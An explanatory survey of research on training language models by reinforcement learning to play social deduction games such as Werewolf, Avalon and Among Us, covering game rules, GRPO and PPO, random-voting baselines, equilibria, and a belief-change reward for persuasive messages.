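# Training Language Models by Reinforcement Learning in Hidden-Role and Social Deduction Games

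## The games and the training methods

In hidden-role games, also called social deduction games, every player has a secret role and a small group tries to avoid detection by the other players. Werewolf, Avalon and Among Us are well-known examples. Players talk, accuse one another and vote. Researchers have recently used reinforcement learning to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to play these games. The model plays many games and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely.

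Hidden-role games are appealing for training partly because they require free conversation, yet the rules determine who won, so no judge is needed. Most conversations have no objective score, so developers who want socially capable models usually use another language model as a judge. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such judges as expensive, noisy and open to exploitation.

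### A false claim in Werewolf

Suppose seven people play Werewolf. Tom and Max are the Werewolves and know each other's roles. Ruth is the Seer, who may check one player every night. Ines is the Doctor, and Paul, Kate and Omar are ordinary Villagers. On the first night the Werewolves kill Omar, while Ruth checks Tom and learns that he is a Werewolf. In the morning she tells the others. Tom then says that he is the real Seer, that he checked Ruth, and that she is a Werewolf.

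The game has only one Seer, so Ines, Paul and Kate can work out that at least one of the two is lying, but not which one. Tom and Max will vote against Ruth, and Ruth will vote against Tom, so Ruth needs all three undecided votes to eliminate him. With only two, the vote would tie 3–3. If the group eliminates Ruth instead, five players remain, and one more successful kill leaves two Werewolves facing two others, which wins the Werewolves the game.

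Ines, Paul and Kate have to infer who is lying from what people say and do. Ruth already knows Tom's role, but she can still lose if she doesn't convince the other three. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) bases its training method on the fact that a villager who has found the Werewolves must still word the accusation so that others vote for it. Tom also has to persuade the others, with a lie that fits what they have already seen.

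### The rules

**Werewolf** alternates between night and day. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses a seven-player version with two Werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and three Villagers. Each night the Werewolves choose a victim, the Seer learns whether one player is a Werewolf, and the Doctor protects one player without knowing whom the Werewolves chose. If the Doctor picks the same player, nobody dies. By day the survivors speak in turn and then vote, and the player with the most votes leaves the game. The Werewolves win when they equal the other remaining players in number, and the other players win when both Werewolves are out. In the six-player version that He and colleagues use, a Witch replaces the Doctor and can save one victim and poison one player per game.

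Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) built a text version of the video game **Among Us** for *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Four crewmates and one imposter move through a grid of rooms and see only what happens in their own room. Crewmates have tasks to finish and see nothing while doing them. The imposter can kill a crewmate in the same room but must then wait before killing again. A crewmate who finds a body can report it. Each player then speaks twice and votes, and the player with the most votes leaves the game. The crewmates win by ejecting the imposter or finishing every task, and the imposter wins when only one crewmate is left. Because players move through rooms, they can argue from things they saw, such as who walked away from a body, whereas Werewolf players argue mostly about claims that nobody else can check.

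**Avalon** replaces killing with missions. In the five-player game, Merlin and two Servants of Arthur are good, and the Assassin and a Minion of Mordred are evil. A leader proposes a team, everyone votes on it openly, and the members of an approved team secretly pass or fail the mission. A single fail vote usually defeats the mission, and the players learn only the number of fail votes. If four proposals for the same mission are rejected, the fifth team goes without a vote. Evil wins if three missions fail. If three succeed, the Assassin guesses who Merlin is, and evil wins if the guess is correct and good wins if it is not.

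Merlin knows who is evil and must help the good players without making that knowledge obvious. *AvalonBench* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one player reasons so accurately from the voting record that the Assassin correctly identifies that player as Merlin. Servants can protect Merlin by pretending to know more than they do.

**One Night Werewolf** has one night, one discussion and one vote, and roles can change hands during the night. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning to Discuss Strategically* that the Seer's honest report can therefore be out of date by morning. The Seer acts before the Robber, who may swap roles with another player. If the Seer sees a Werewolf, the Robber may then take that role. Some versions add a Troublemaker, who swaps two other players' roles without looking, so those two may be wrong about their own side. The village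 wins if it votes out whoever holds the Werewolf role at the end.

He and colleagues also use five smaller games:

| Game | Sides | The secret | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undercover | Four Civilians, two Undercovers | The Civilians share a word. The Undercovers have a related one, and players see only their own | Players describe their word and vote each round. Civilians must remove both Undercovers before only one player of each side remains |
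| Insider | Four Citizens, one Insider | Only the Insider knows the word | Players find the word through yes/no questions, then vote on who the Insider is. If nobody guesses the word, all lose |
| Spyfall | Three players, one Spy | The Spy does not know the location that the others share | Players question each other and vote. The Spy wins by lasting until one other player remains |
| Resistance | Three Resistance members, two Spies | The Spies know each other | Missions as in Avalon, without Merlin or the Assassin |
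| Chameleon | Four Citizens, one Chameleon | The Chameleon does not know which of 16 words is the secret one | One-word clues, a discussion, then a vote. A caught Chameleon still wins by naming the word |

In all of these games, a *majority side* has to find its opponents and a *hidden side* has to avoid discovery. The hidden side usually knows more than the majority, except in Spyfall and Chameleon, where the lone hidden player lacks a fact that everyone else has.

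### How a language model becomes a player

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To let a model play, researchers represent the whole game as text. At each turn, the input contains the rules, the player's secret role and what that player has seen and heard so far, and the model outputs a speech, a vote or a move. In *AvalonBench*, the input also includes a running summary of earlier rounds, because five players can easily produce 5,000 words of talk in one game, too much for a model such as GPT-3.5-turbo to take in at once.

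The game program only accepts actions in a fixed form. Light and colleagues pass the player's answer to a second model, which turns "I would like to choose players 1, 3, and 4" into a set of three numbers. Sarkar and colleagues restrict the model's choice to legal moves. He and colleagues require a structured format, and an unreadable answer counts as no action and lowers the reward. The game program then adds public speeches to the transcript that every player receives at the next turn, but keeps night moves private.

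A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action for every history a player might face. A language model is a policy, since the probability of a whole speech is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. He and colleagues call a starting arrangement of roles and models a *deal*, one playthrough of a deal an *episode*, and a single speech, vote or move a *turn*. A *reward* is a number that the training program assigns to what happened. An *outcome reward* depends only on the result of the game. In their experiments with outcome rewards, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, give 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Researchers can also reward events during the game, such as a correct guess about a role or a message that makes other crewmates more certain of the true imposter's identity.

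### Imitation, PPO and GRPO

Training often begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, which raises the probability the model assigns to the words in recorded examples. He and colleagues recorded games by three stronger models, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B, and kept those models' turns from the 292 of 486 episodes that they won. They then trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 32 billion parameters, to reproduce these turns. This teaches the format and a reasonable style of play, but the training set includes the winners' poor speeches along with their good ones.

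In reinforcement learning, the model trains on games it plays itself. The *advantage* of an attempt measures how much better or worse it turned out than expected. Training makes the attempt's tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Methods differ in how they estimate the expected result. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which Sarkar and colleagues use, trains a value function alongside the policy to predict the reward still to come. PPO also limits how much a single update can gain from changing the probability of any one token.

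According to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the value function takes a lot of computation because it is typically a model about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when the only reward comes at the end. Zhang and colleagues note that games make it even harder to train, because it would have to predict how a whole group of players will interact.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced for mathematics problems, removes the need for a value function. The model attempts the same problem many times, and the average reward of those attempts is used as the expected reward. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this reduces the sets of model weights held in memory from three to two. In a hidden-role game, the repeated problem can be a deal. He et al. fix the seating and the random seed and play each deal eight times,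 with the games diverging as players choose different words. Each training step uses 36 deals and therefore takes 288 games.

The advantage of attempt *i* is

A*ᵢ* = (r*ᵢ* − m) / s

where r*ᵢ* is its reward, m is the mean reward of the group and s is the standard deviation. Take a deal that the model's side wins in three of eight replays, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The mean is 3/8, or 0.375. The standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), about 0.484. Each win therefore gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about **+1.29**, and each loss gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about **−0.77**. Rewards of +1 and −1 would give the same two numbers, because the formula removes the scale. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the convention for the standard deviation matters: dividing by seven instead of eight when computing it, as is common for small samples, would give +1.21 and −0.72.

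Rare results count for more. If the model wins only one replay in eight, that win gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each loss gets −0.38. If it wins or loses all eight, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about how to win from eight full games. Opponents that are far too weak or far too strong are therefore poor for training.

Within a game, GRPO also gives every step of an attempt the same credit, whereas PPO can give each token its own signal (*FIPO*, 2026). If Ruth exposes Tom and the village votes her out anyway, her accurate accusation gets −0.77, as does everything else her side's learning players said. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by comparing smaller units. *The Stackelberg Speaker* applies GRPO to eight rewordings of one speech at one point in the game and scores each by how it shifts the next player's likely reply.

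### The KL penalty and the other players

A reward for winning does not depend on whether the speeches are in English, so most of these methods add a *KL penalty*, which grows as the trained model's word probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) *DeepSeekMath* estimates the penalty for each token as q − ln q − 1, where q is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the trained model's. The penalty is zero when the two probabilities are equal (q = 1) and about 0.19 when training has doubled the token's probability (q = 0.5). The penalty is weighted by a coefficient, 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.02 for He and colleagues. When Sarkar and colleagues set theirs too low, all their models trained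 by reinforcement learning began producing random tokens after a few rounds.

Who plays the other seats affects what the model can learn. A *frozen model* plays in the games, but training does not change it. In *single-seat training*, the learning model controls one player and frozen models control the rest. The learning model can instead control a whole team. In *self-play*, it plays against itself or its earlier versions. Teammates trained together may develop a *private convention*, a shared habit that wins games without any deduction and fails as soon as an unfamiliar player joins. Sarkar and colleagues keep one crewmate frozen for this reason. Another check is the *held-out game*, which researchers use only for testing.

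### Winning, identifying roles and moving other players

A win rate is the easiest result to report, but it is among the harder ones to interpret because it depends on the opponents, the number of players on each side and how often random play would win. It also doesn't show how the win came about, since a player might vote correctly on a hunch.

Researchers can score *role identification* separately. Zhang and colleagues ask a player for a private list of suspects and compare it with the true roles. They use the F1 score, which falls when the player misses a Werewolf or suspects an innocent player. In a game with two Werewolves, a villager who names only one of them scores 0.67, and a villager who names one Werewolf and one innocent player scores 0.5. A simpler measure is *accusation accuracy*, the share of votes or accusations that land on a real member of the hidden side. It requires only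 the game record, but it doesn't distinguish a villager who worked out a Werewolf's identity from one who repeated the Seer's accusation.

Zhang and colleagues measure a player's influence by how the other players vote. In one of their Avalon experiments, the other players vote on a proposed team before and after hearing the trained player's message, so the change between the two votes is a fairly direct measure of the message's effect. In full games, the researchers count how often others follow the vote a player argued for. This is weaker evidence, since some of them may have already meant to vote that way.

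Persuasion without sound judgement can hurt a player's own side. Zhang and colleagues tested this in Werewolf with prompts alone, before any training. Qwen3-4B won 21% of its games on the majority side. Its win rate fell to 12% when it was instructed to plan its influence on others, but rose to 34% when it was also instructed to track roles. Skill can also differ by side. In *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), a tournament of ten models over 22 social games, GPT-5-mini ranked first on the majority side of Resistance but only near the middle as a Spy.

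### From fixed messages to trained models

Programs for these games predate large language models. Early Werewolf agents exchanged messages from a predefined protocol or filled in templates. Jin and colleagues mention a One Night Werewolf system that chose its statements from a fixed set. DeepRole, an Avalon program, played without any conversation.

Large language models made free conversation possible, and by 2023 researchers were giving general-purpose models the rules and a role and letting them play with no further training. In *AvalonBench*, ChatGPT played against simple rule-based opponents and did worse than a rule-based player on the good side (winning 22.2% of games, compared with 38.2%) but slightly better on the evil side (66.7%, compared with 61.8%). Xu and colleagues showed that a model may reason correctly and still play badly because its choices are biased. In 100 games of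 rock-paper-scissors, GPT-4 concluded every time that a player should choose at random, but it still chose Rock too often, which an opponent could exploit by always playing Paper.

Early systems used reinforcement learning to train a separate component rather than the language model itself. Xu and colleagues had a language model propose several different actions and trained a small network to choose among them. Jin and colleagues trained a policy to pick a discussion tactic, such as honest evidence or deceptive accusation, and left the wording to an untrained model. *The Stackelberg Speaker* argues that such systems reduce conversation to a choice from a short list, and it trains a model to rewrite the speeches themselves. Sarkar and colleagues trained a single language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to move, talk and vote. In their 2026 experiments, both Zhang and colleagues and He,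 Li and colleagues also trained the playing model directly, across several games and with models of up to 32 billion parameters.

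## What theory says about winning and learning in hidden-role games

### The formal model

To train players by reinforcement learning, researchers need a precise description of the game. Sarkar and colleagues use a *partially observable Markov game*, a standard model of several players who act in a changing situation and each see only part of it. It consists of:

- a number of players, *n*
- a set of states *S*, where a state is everything that is true at one moment, including the secret roles
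- a set of actions *A*, such as moving, speaking and voting
- a transition function *P*, which gives the probability of each next state once the players have acted
- an observation function *O*, which determines what each player sees
- a reward function *r*, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less

They add to this the question "who is the imposter?", with a set of possible answers *Q* and a correct answer *q*. In Among Us the possible answers are the votes, so answering is a move in the game. The game program assigns the roles, so it stores *q* from the start, and researchers can check any vote or guess against it without waiting for the game to end.

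Crewmates receive +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the imposter's rewards are reversed. The game is *zero-sum* between the teams, meaning one team's gain is the other's loss. Teammates all share the same result, so they should cooperate even if it means being eliminated. If eliminating Ruth would prove that she was the Seer and help the village win, she should ask to be eliminated. *Vote-Left* (Knight, 2026) analyses the television game *The Traitors*, where only the survivors share the prize, so a player has no reason to make that sacrifice. Rewarding survival would have the same effect in a training game.

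The majority's members share a goal with teammates they can't identify. Whatever Ruth announces to the village, Tom and Max hear too.

### How often random voting wins

Suppose two Werewolves and five Villagers play without special roles, the game starts with a night kill, and each vote removes a random player. The first kill leaves two Werewolves and four Villagers, so the first vote removes a Werewolf with probability 2/6 = 1/3. If it removes a Villager, the next kill leaves two players on each side and the Werewolves win. If it removes a Werewolf, the next kill leaves one Werewolf and three Villagers. The village then wins only if the second vote removes the last Werewolf, which has probability 1/4. The village therefore wins 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 of games, about 8%.

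With one imposter and four crewmates, the order of events matters even more. If a vote comes first, the crewmates have a 1/5 chance of ejecting the imposter. If they miss, the imposter kills a crewmate, and the remaining players vote again with a 1/3 chance of ejecting the imposter. The crewmates therefore win 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3 = 7/15 of games, or 47%. If a kill comes first, they get only one vote, among four players, and win 1/4 of games.

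Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, gives a general rule for such calculations. (Mafia is the game from which Werewolf derives.) Let *w*(*n*, *m*) be the hidden side's chance of winning when *n* players, *m* of them hidden, are about to vote. Then

*w*(*n*, *m*) = ((*n* − *m*)/*n*) · *w*(*n* − 2, *m*) + (*m*/*n*) · *w*(*n* − 2, *m* − 1)

The first term covers votes that remove a majority player, and the second covers votes that remove a hidden one. In both cases the night kill then removes another majority player. In Migdał's version, the hidden side wins only when it outnumbers the others, so when one player remains on each side, the vote ties and a coin toss decides it. This rule raises the crewmates' chance of winning the kill-first game from 1/4 to 5/8.

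| Players | Hidden players | Rules | Majority wins by random voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | Vote first | 46.7% |
| 5 | 1 | Kill first | 25.0% |
| 5 | 1 | Kill first, coin toss at one against one | 62.5% |
| 7 | 2 | Vote first | 22.9% |
| 7 | 2 | Kill first | 8.3% |

Win rates from different rule sets therefore can't be compared directly. A village win rate of 30% is more than three times chance under the rules in the last row, but below chance under those in the first. Special roles and the tasks in Among Us also change the baseline.

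One way around this is to score each elimination instead of each game. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies*, did so for 7,416 games of Mafia among groups of 8 to 100 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, which kept notes between games but received no reinforcement learning. If *h* is the probability that a vote hits a hidden player, their measure θ satisfies

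ln(*h*/(1 − *h*)) = ln(*m*/(*n* − *m*)) + θ

Random voting gives θ = 0. When one of four players is hidden, θ = 1 means that the vote picks the hidden player 48% of the time, compared with 25% for random voting. θ corrects for the number of players on each side, but not for how much evidence the rules give them.

### Random voting as the best strategy

If nobody has special information, random elimination is also the best the majority can do. *Mafia* (Braverman, Etesami and Mossel, 2008) proves this with a simple procedure. The players simultaneously announce numbers, divide the sum by the number of players, and eliminate the player matching the remainder. One honest random number is enough to make the outcome random, and the citizens have enough votes to enforce it. No other plan does better, because the mafia can act exactly like citizens under any plan until the mafia outnumber them. Migdał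 points out that this analysis leaves out giveaways such as turning red when accused. Real players can use such evidence to beat the baseline.

The village can also do worse if the players can't choose a random victim together and each villager votes at random instead. The hidden players can then all vote for the same villager, and nobody can tell their votes from random ones. In the seven-player game that starts with a vote, Knight calculates that this cuts the village's chance of winning from 22.9% to 10.4%.

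Knight's remedy is for everyone to vote for the next surviving player in an agreed order. Each player then receives one vote, so the tie-break picks at random. Anyone who votes differently is immediately visible, and the others vote that player out the next day. Near the end of the game this punishment comes too late, so the village should return to random votes. The combined strategy brings the village's chance of winning back up to 16.7%.

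Huang and Xiao's agents showed the same weakness when they voted without speaking. In six of nine combinations of group size and mafia size, their votes hit the mafia less often than chance. Groups that made simultaneous statements did better than silent groups in all nine combinations, while groups that spoke in turn did clearly better in only three.

### How many hidden players make a fair game

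Because the mafia also kills at night, a small mafia can have a fair chance against a large population. Braverman and colleagues showed that without a detective (the Seer's equivalent), the two sides have comparable chances of winning when the mafia's size is proportional to √*R*, where *R* is the number of players. In their simulations, an even game needed about 0.643√*R* mafia members, or six or seven among 100 players. Yao (2008) argued in *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* that their theorem as stated did not guarantee the square-root result, and proved the result separately.

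If the citizens have a single detective, the mafia needs to be a fixed share of the population to keep a reasonable chance of winning. In a very large game, a mafia of 1% would almost certainly win without a detective, but the citizens have a real chance with one.

The detective achieves this mainly by finding citizens. A detective who checks one player per round would typically live long enough to check only about half the mafia, and the remaining half would still be too many. In Braverman and colleagues' strategy, the detective stays hidden at first and checks players at random. The detective then sends the confirmed citizens an encrypted list of one another's names and asks the group to vote the detective out. The elimination reveals the detective's role, which proves that the list is genuine. The listed citizens can then coordinate their votes in secret, as the mafia coordinates its kills.

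*How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)* (Brand, 2026) gives the first provably optimal strategies for a game with a detective, in the case of one detective and one mafia member. The players use cryptography to publish a set of messages without showing who sent which. The detective's message contains a key for checking later signed messages and a random order of elimination that leaves out the detective. Each name in the order stays secret until its turn.

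In a five-player game that starts with a vote, the group removes one of the four players other than the detective and picks the mafia member with probability 1/4. After a miss, the mafia member kills one of the three others at random. With probability 1/3 the victim is the detective, and the final vote is a guess among three players. Otherwise the detective checks one of the two remaining suspects and learns who the mafia member is. The citizens win with probability 1/4 + 3/4 × (1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3) = 5/6, or 83%, compared with 47% without a detective.

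The advantage grows with the number of players. Brand's calculations suggest that the lone mafia member wins about 1/*n* of games when *n* is odd and 1.5/*n* when it is even. With 101 players that is about 1%, compared with 12% without a detective.

### Equilibria and private communication

Game theorists usually define good play as a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. In *Hidden-Role Games*, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023) consider this too weak for teams, since a team can be stuck with a poor plan that no single member can improve. They instead define a *hidden-role equilibrium* as the majority's best joint strategy against a hidden side that knows that strategy and responds as well as possible.

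The majority has to commit to its strategy first. If the hidden side committed first, the majority could agree on a long random password that its opponents did not know. Every majority player would say it at the start, which would reveal who was on the hidden side. Frozen opponents in training have already committed to a strategy, so a majority team that trains together against them could settle on such a password as a private convention.

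How much the majority can achieve depends on whether its members can talk privately. Carminati and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which *n* players, one of them a secret adversary, each choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The majority wins only if all *n* choices match. Public discussion doesn't help, because the adversary hears the plan and chooses the other number. The majority wins 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of the time, or 1/16 with five players.

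Now suppose that a trusted coordinator can privately tell each player what to choose. The coordinator picks at random from the 12 five-digit strings of 0s and 1s in which all digits match or exactly one differs. If the adversary receives a 0, there are six equally likely possibilities. In one of them everybody else has a 0, in another everybody else has a 1, and in the other four the majority's own choices differ, so it has already lost. Whichever digit the adversary chooses, the majority wins in one of the six cases. With *n* players, the majority's chance of winning is 1/(*n* + 1). Players who can send private messages can simulate the coordinator with cryptography as long as more than half of them are honest.

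Carminati and colleagues also computed exact values for five-player Avalon. One of their methods was counterfactual regret minimization, which the earlier program DeepRole also used. The good side wins 30% of games with no special roles and 66.7% with Merlin. In the equilibrium with Merlin, the good side always completes three missions, and evil identifies Merlin one time in three. That is no better than guessing at random among the three good players, so Merlin's knowledge helps the team without giving Merlin away. If Merlin can't see one of the evil players, the good side's win rate falls to 41%.

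These values assume private communication and perfect opponents. A language model may win more often against weak opponents, and a team that has to speak openly in English may not be able to reach these values. Carminati and colleagues expect optimal play to involve cryptographic exchanges that look nothing like natural language. Training with a KL penalty rules out much of this kind of communication, so these equilibria are a poor guide to what a trained model should say.

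### Revealing a role and imitating honest players

Revealing a role is most useful when the claim is hard to fake. Carminati and colleagues describe a game in which two honest players and one hidden player elect one of the three, and that player's team wins. If the two honest roles are identical, the hidden player can claim the same role, and the honest side wins at most 2/3 of the time. If the honest roles have different names, all three players announce a role. The hidden player can copy only one of the names, so anyone whose claim is unique must be honest, and the honest side always wins by electing that player.

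Werewolf is harder because there are two Werewolves. Brand's proof relies on a lone mafia member being unable to pretend to be the detective and an ordinary citizen at once, but Tom can claim to be the Seer while Max poses as a Villager. Braverman and colleagues suggest eliminating all rival detectives in the order they spoke. In a large game, a false claim then hurts the mafia more than it helps, but Ruth's village is too small to risk eliminating her first.

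Ruth still has good reason to speak if the others are likely to believe her. Once Tom is gone and the Werewolves have killed again, one Werewolf faces three other players, who would win 1/4 of games even if the vote were random, three times the original 1/12. Waiting would let her check more players, but she might die first. In Huang and Xiao's games with a detective, the mafia killed detectives who announced themselves the following night in 40 of 46 cases. Citizens won 65% of the games with a detective and 61% of comparable games without one, too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

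The hidden side has to sound like the majority, since any message that an honest player could not have sent exposes the sender. Huang and Xiao's mafia agents failed at this in their first games with simultaneous statements. Citizens claimed to be citizens in 91% of their opening statements, but mafia members did so in only 30%, and the first vote hit the mafia three times as often as a random vote would. When agents spoke in turn, mafia members learned from earlier speakers. Only 2% claimed to be citizens if nobody else had, compared with 39% after three others had. In the simultaneous games, by contrast, most citizens stopped making the claim within two or three rounds of rewriting their notes, so leaving it out was no longer much of a clue.

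### What one result reveals about one message

A message affects the result only through what the listeners believe and do. Jin and colleagues worked this out for a three-player One Night Werewolf game with two Werewolves and a Robber. A win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. Let α be the probability that the original Werewolves assign to the Robber not having swapped roles. In the equilibria they describe, the Robber's expected payoff is

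1 + 1/(2α) − 1/(4α²)

This is −1 when α is 1/4 and +1 when α is 1/2, whatever the Robber actually did. Jin and colleagues take the beliefs as given, so the formula gives the value of a belief but doesn't show which words would create it. If everyone ignores the discussion, speech has no value, so a model can't learn to speak well from listeners who don't respond.

Even when listeners do respond, a win or loss says little about any one message. Sarkar and colleagues consider a reward for winning too sparse to teach good discussion, and a single player's history in their game often runs to tens of thousands of tokens. Suppose a certain accusation raises the chance of winning from 50% to 52%. If researchers play *N* games with it and *N* without it, the standard error of the difference in win rates is

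√(0.50 × 0.50/*N* + 0.52 × 0.48/*N*) ≈ √(0.5/*N*)

For a difference of 0.02 to equal two standard errors, *N* must be about 5,000, or 10,000 games in total. Even then, the measured difference would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. Reaching that threshold in four out of five experiments would take about 10,000 games of each kind. In He and colleagues' training, which used 288 games per step, 10,000 games take about 35 steps, during which the model's way of speaking changes.

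Reinforcement learning adjusts habits that recur in many games, so it doesn't have to test every message separately. A habit that improves every vote has a larger effect than a single good speech. By Huang and Xiao's figures for 16 players with three mafia members, raising the odds of a correct elimination by 10% at every vote would raise the citizens' win rate by nearly 5 percentage points. About 900 games with the improvement and 900 without it would be enough to detect that difference at two standard errors.

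Researchers can also measure how a message changes a listener's vote. Suppose an accusation raises one listener's probability of voting for the imposter from 40% to 60%, and that this vote turns a loss into a win one time in ten. The accusation again raises the win rate by only 2 points. But researchers who record the listener's vote need only about 48 games with the accusation and 48 without it to detect the change in voting at the same threshold.

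## Rewarding messages that change what listeners believe: the Among Us experiment

Asking listeners how they would vote before and after a message shows its effect in far fewer games than counting wins and losses. Sarkar and colleagues used this measurement as a training reward in their text version of Among Us. Without recordings of human games to imitate, their crewmates learned by playing, with two extra training signals: how likely they were to vote for the true imposter, and how much their messages raised that likelihood across the crew.

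### The game and the silent poll

The standard game has a 2 × 2 grid of rooms and four crewmates with four tasks each. At every step, a player reads which room it is in, who else is there, whether anyone is leaving, and which actions are legal. Each action has its own token, as in a multiple-choice test. A crewmate doing a task looks the same as a player who is waiting, so the imposter can pretend to work by standing still.

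When someone reports a body, the game program moves all living players to a central room and announces who died and who found the body. It then goes through the players twice in a random order, letting each player send a message of up to 20 tokens per turn. This is roughly the length of the longest ready-made messages in the original game's "quick chat". After the discussion, players vote or abstain. Nobody is voted out if the vote ties or if abstaining gets the most votes.

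Abstaining can be a good move. Suppose the imposter has killed one crewmate, leaving three crewmates and the imposter. If they eject someone at random, they find the imposter 1/4 of the time, and if they eject a crewmate, the next kill ends the game. If they all abstain and the imposter kills again, a random ejection among the last three players succeeds 1/3 of the time, but they only get that vote if someone reports the second body.

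Before the discussion and between messages, the program also prompts every living crewmate to name the player it would vote for right now. It records the probability the model assigns to each possible vote, which reveals shifts too small to change the crewmate's first choice. The other players don't see the answers, which have no effect on the game. Sarkar and colleagues use the probability of voting for the true imposter as a stand-in for the crewmate's belief.

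Sarkar and colleagues chose RWKV, a recurrent language model, because the game records are long. Most language models are transformers, which compare each new token with all the earlier ones, so the computation per token grows as the game goes on. A recurrent model compresses everything it has processed into a state of fixed size and updates this state with each token, so the computation per token stays the same. Every training run with the 1.5-billion-parameter version took less than 48 hours on a single graphics processor.

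### Training crewmates to name the imposter

A reward for winning is a poor teacher of voting. Suppose Green is the imposter and Blue, Pink and Yellow are the living crewmates. Blue has worked out the truth and votes for Green. Pink and Yellow each vote at random for one of the other three players, and Green votes for a random crewmate. Both Pink and Yellow vote for Green 1/9 of the time. Exactly one of them does so 4/9 of the time, and Green then leaves unless the two remaining votes fall on the same crewmate and force a tie, which happens 1/3 of the time. Blue's correct vote therefore leads to Green's ejection in

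1/9 + 4/9 × 2/3 = 11/27

of cases, or 41%. If Blue votes for an innocent player instead, Green still leaves 7% of the time. Training on the outcome alone would often penalize Blue for being right and occasionally reward it for being wrong.

Since the program knows who the imposter is, it can correct each crewmate directly. At every poll, Sarkar and colleagues add a *listening loss*:

*L* = −ln π(*q* | *h*)

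Here *h* is everything the crewmate has seen and heard so far, *q* is a vote for the true imposter, and π(*q* | *h*) is the probability that the crewmate's model assigns to that vote. Training reduces the loss, which is 1.61 when the crewmate gives Green a probability of 0.20 and 0.51 when it gives Green 0.60. This is ordinary supervised learning, and it needs no human labeling because the labels come from the game.

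To choose a model size, the researchers trained five versions of RWKV in this way. The training games used random moves and conversations written by the untrained model. Three of the five sizes show the pattern:

| Parameters | Names the imposter: before training | After | Perplexity on ordinary text: before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 169 million | 15% | 60% | 27.5 | 45.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 20% | 62% | 6.2 | 7.3 |
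| 7 billion | 22% | 65% | 4.1 | 5.2 |

After training, even the smallest model identified the imposter far more often than the largest untrained one. But it lost much of its general language ability, as measured by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. The model with 1.5 billion parameters kept most of that ability, and larger models were only a few points more accurate, so Sarkar and colleagues used the 1.5-billion-parameter model for their main experiments.

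"Listening" is a slightly misleading name for what these models learned, because the listening loss rewards any correct inference, whether the evidence came from a message or from a crewmate's own observations. The untrained RWKV mostly produces unfocused role-play, so the conversations in this first round of training probably contained few useful clues. The models must have learned mainly from what they observed, such as a murder in the same room.

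*Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022) had earlier tried a similar loss on players without language, training four crewmates and an imposter that could only move, act and vote. With standard reinforcement learning, the imposter came to dominate in all ten training runs. The researchers then added a loss for predicting the other players' roles and gave the value function access to the true roles during training. Crewmates came to win mostly by voting in three runs and mostly by finishing tasks in two, while the imposter still dominated the other five. Because the researchers made both changes at once, the experiment doesn't show how much the prediction loss achieved alone.

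### How the belief-change reward works

No such label exists for a good message. The program knows who the imposter is, but it has no list of the sentences that would convince Pink and Yellow. Sarkar and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning for speech and reward a message by its effect on the polls. Let *B* be the sum, over all living crewmates, of the probability of voting for the true imposter. The speaker's reward is

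*r* = *B*(after the message) − *B*(before the message)

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Green is again the imposter, and each crewmate's column gives its probability of voting for Green.

| Event | Blue | Pink | Yellow | Sum *B* | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poll before the discussion | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.00 | |
| Blue says that Green was leaving the room with the body | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.55 | +0.55 |
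| Green accuses Pink | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 1.35 | −0.20 |
| Pink denies it and backs Blue | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 1.80 | +0.45 |
| Yellow says "I don't know" | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 1.80 | 0.00 |

Blue receives +0.55 and Pink +0.45. Pink isn't penalized for the damage Green did, because its reward is measured from the poll just before it spoke. Yellow's message has no effect, so Yellow receives nothing. The changes add up to +0.80, the difference between the last sum and the first, so crewmates can't accumulate reward by repeating a point that everyone already accepts.

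Yellow's listening loss falls from 1.61 to 0.80 after Blue speaks, rises to 1.39 when Green's accusation misleads Yellow, and ends at 0.51. Training to reduce this loss makes Yellow less likely to believe a similar accusation in a later game. The speaking reward relies on this training, since a crewmate can't learn which messages help if its listeners respond to them at random.

The formula sums over every living crewmate, including the speaker. If Blue's own probability had also risen from 0.50 to 0.70 as it spoke, its reward would have been +0.75, even with no additional effect on Pink or Yellow. Sarkar and colleagues describe the aim as convincing other crewmates, so leaving the speaker out of the sum would match it more closely.

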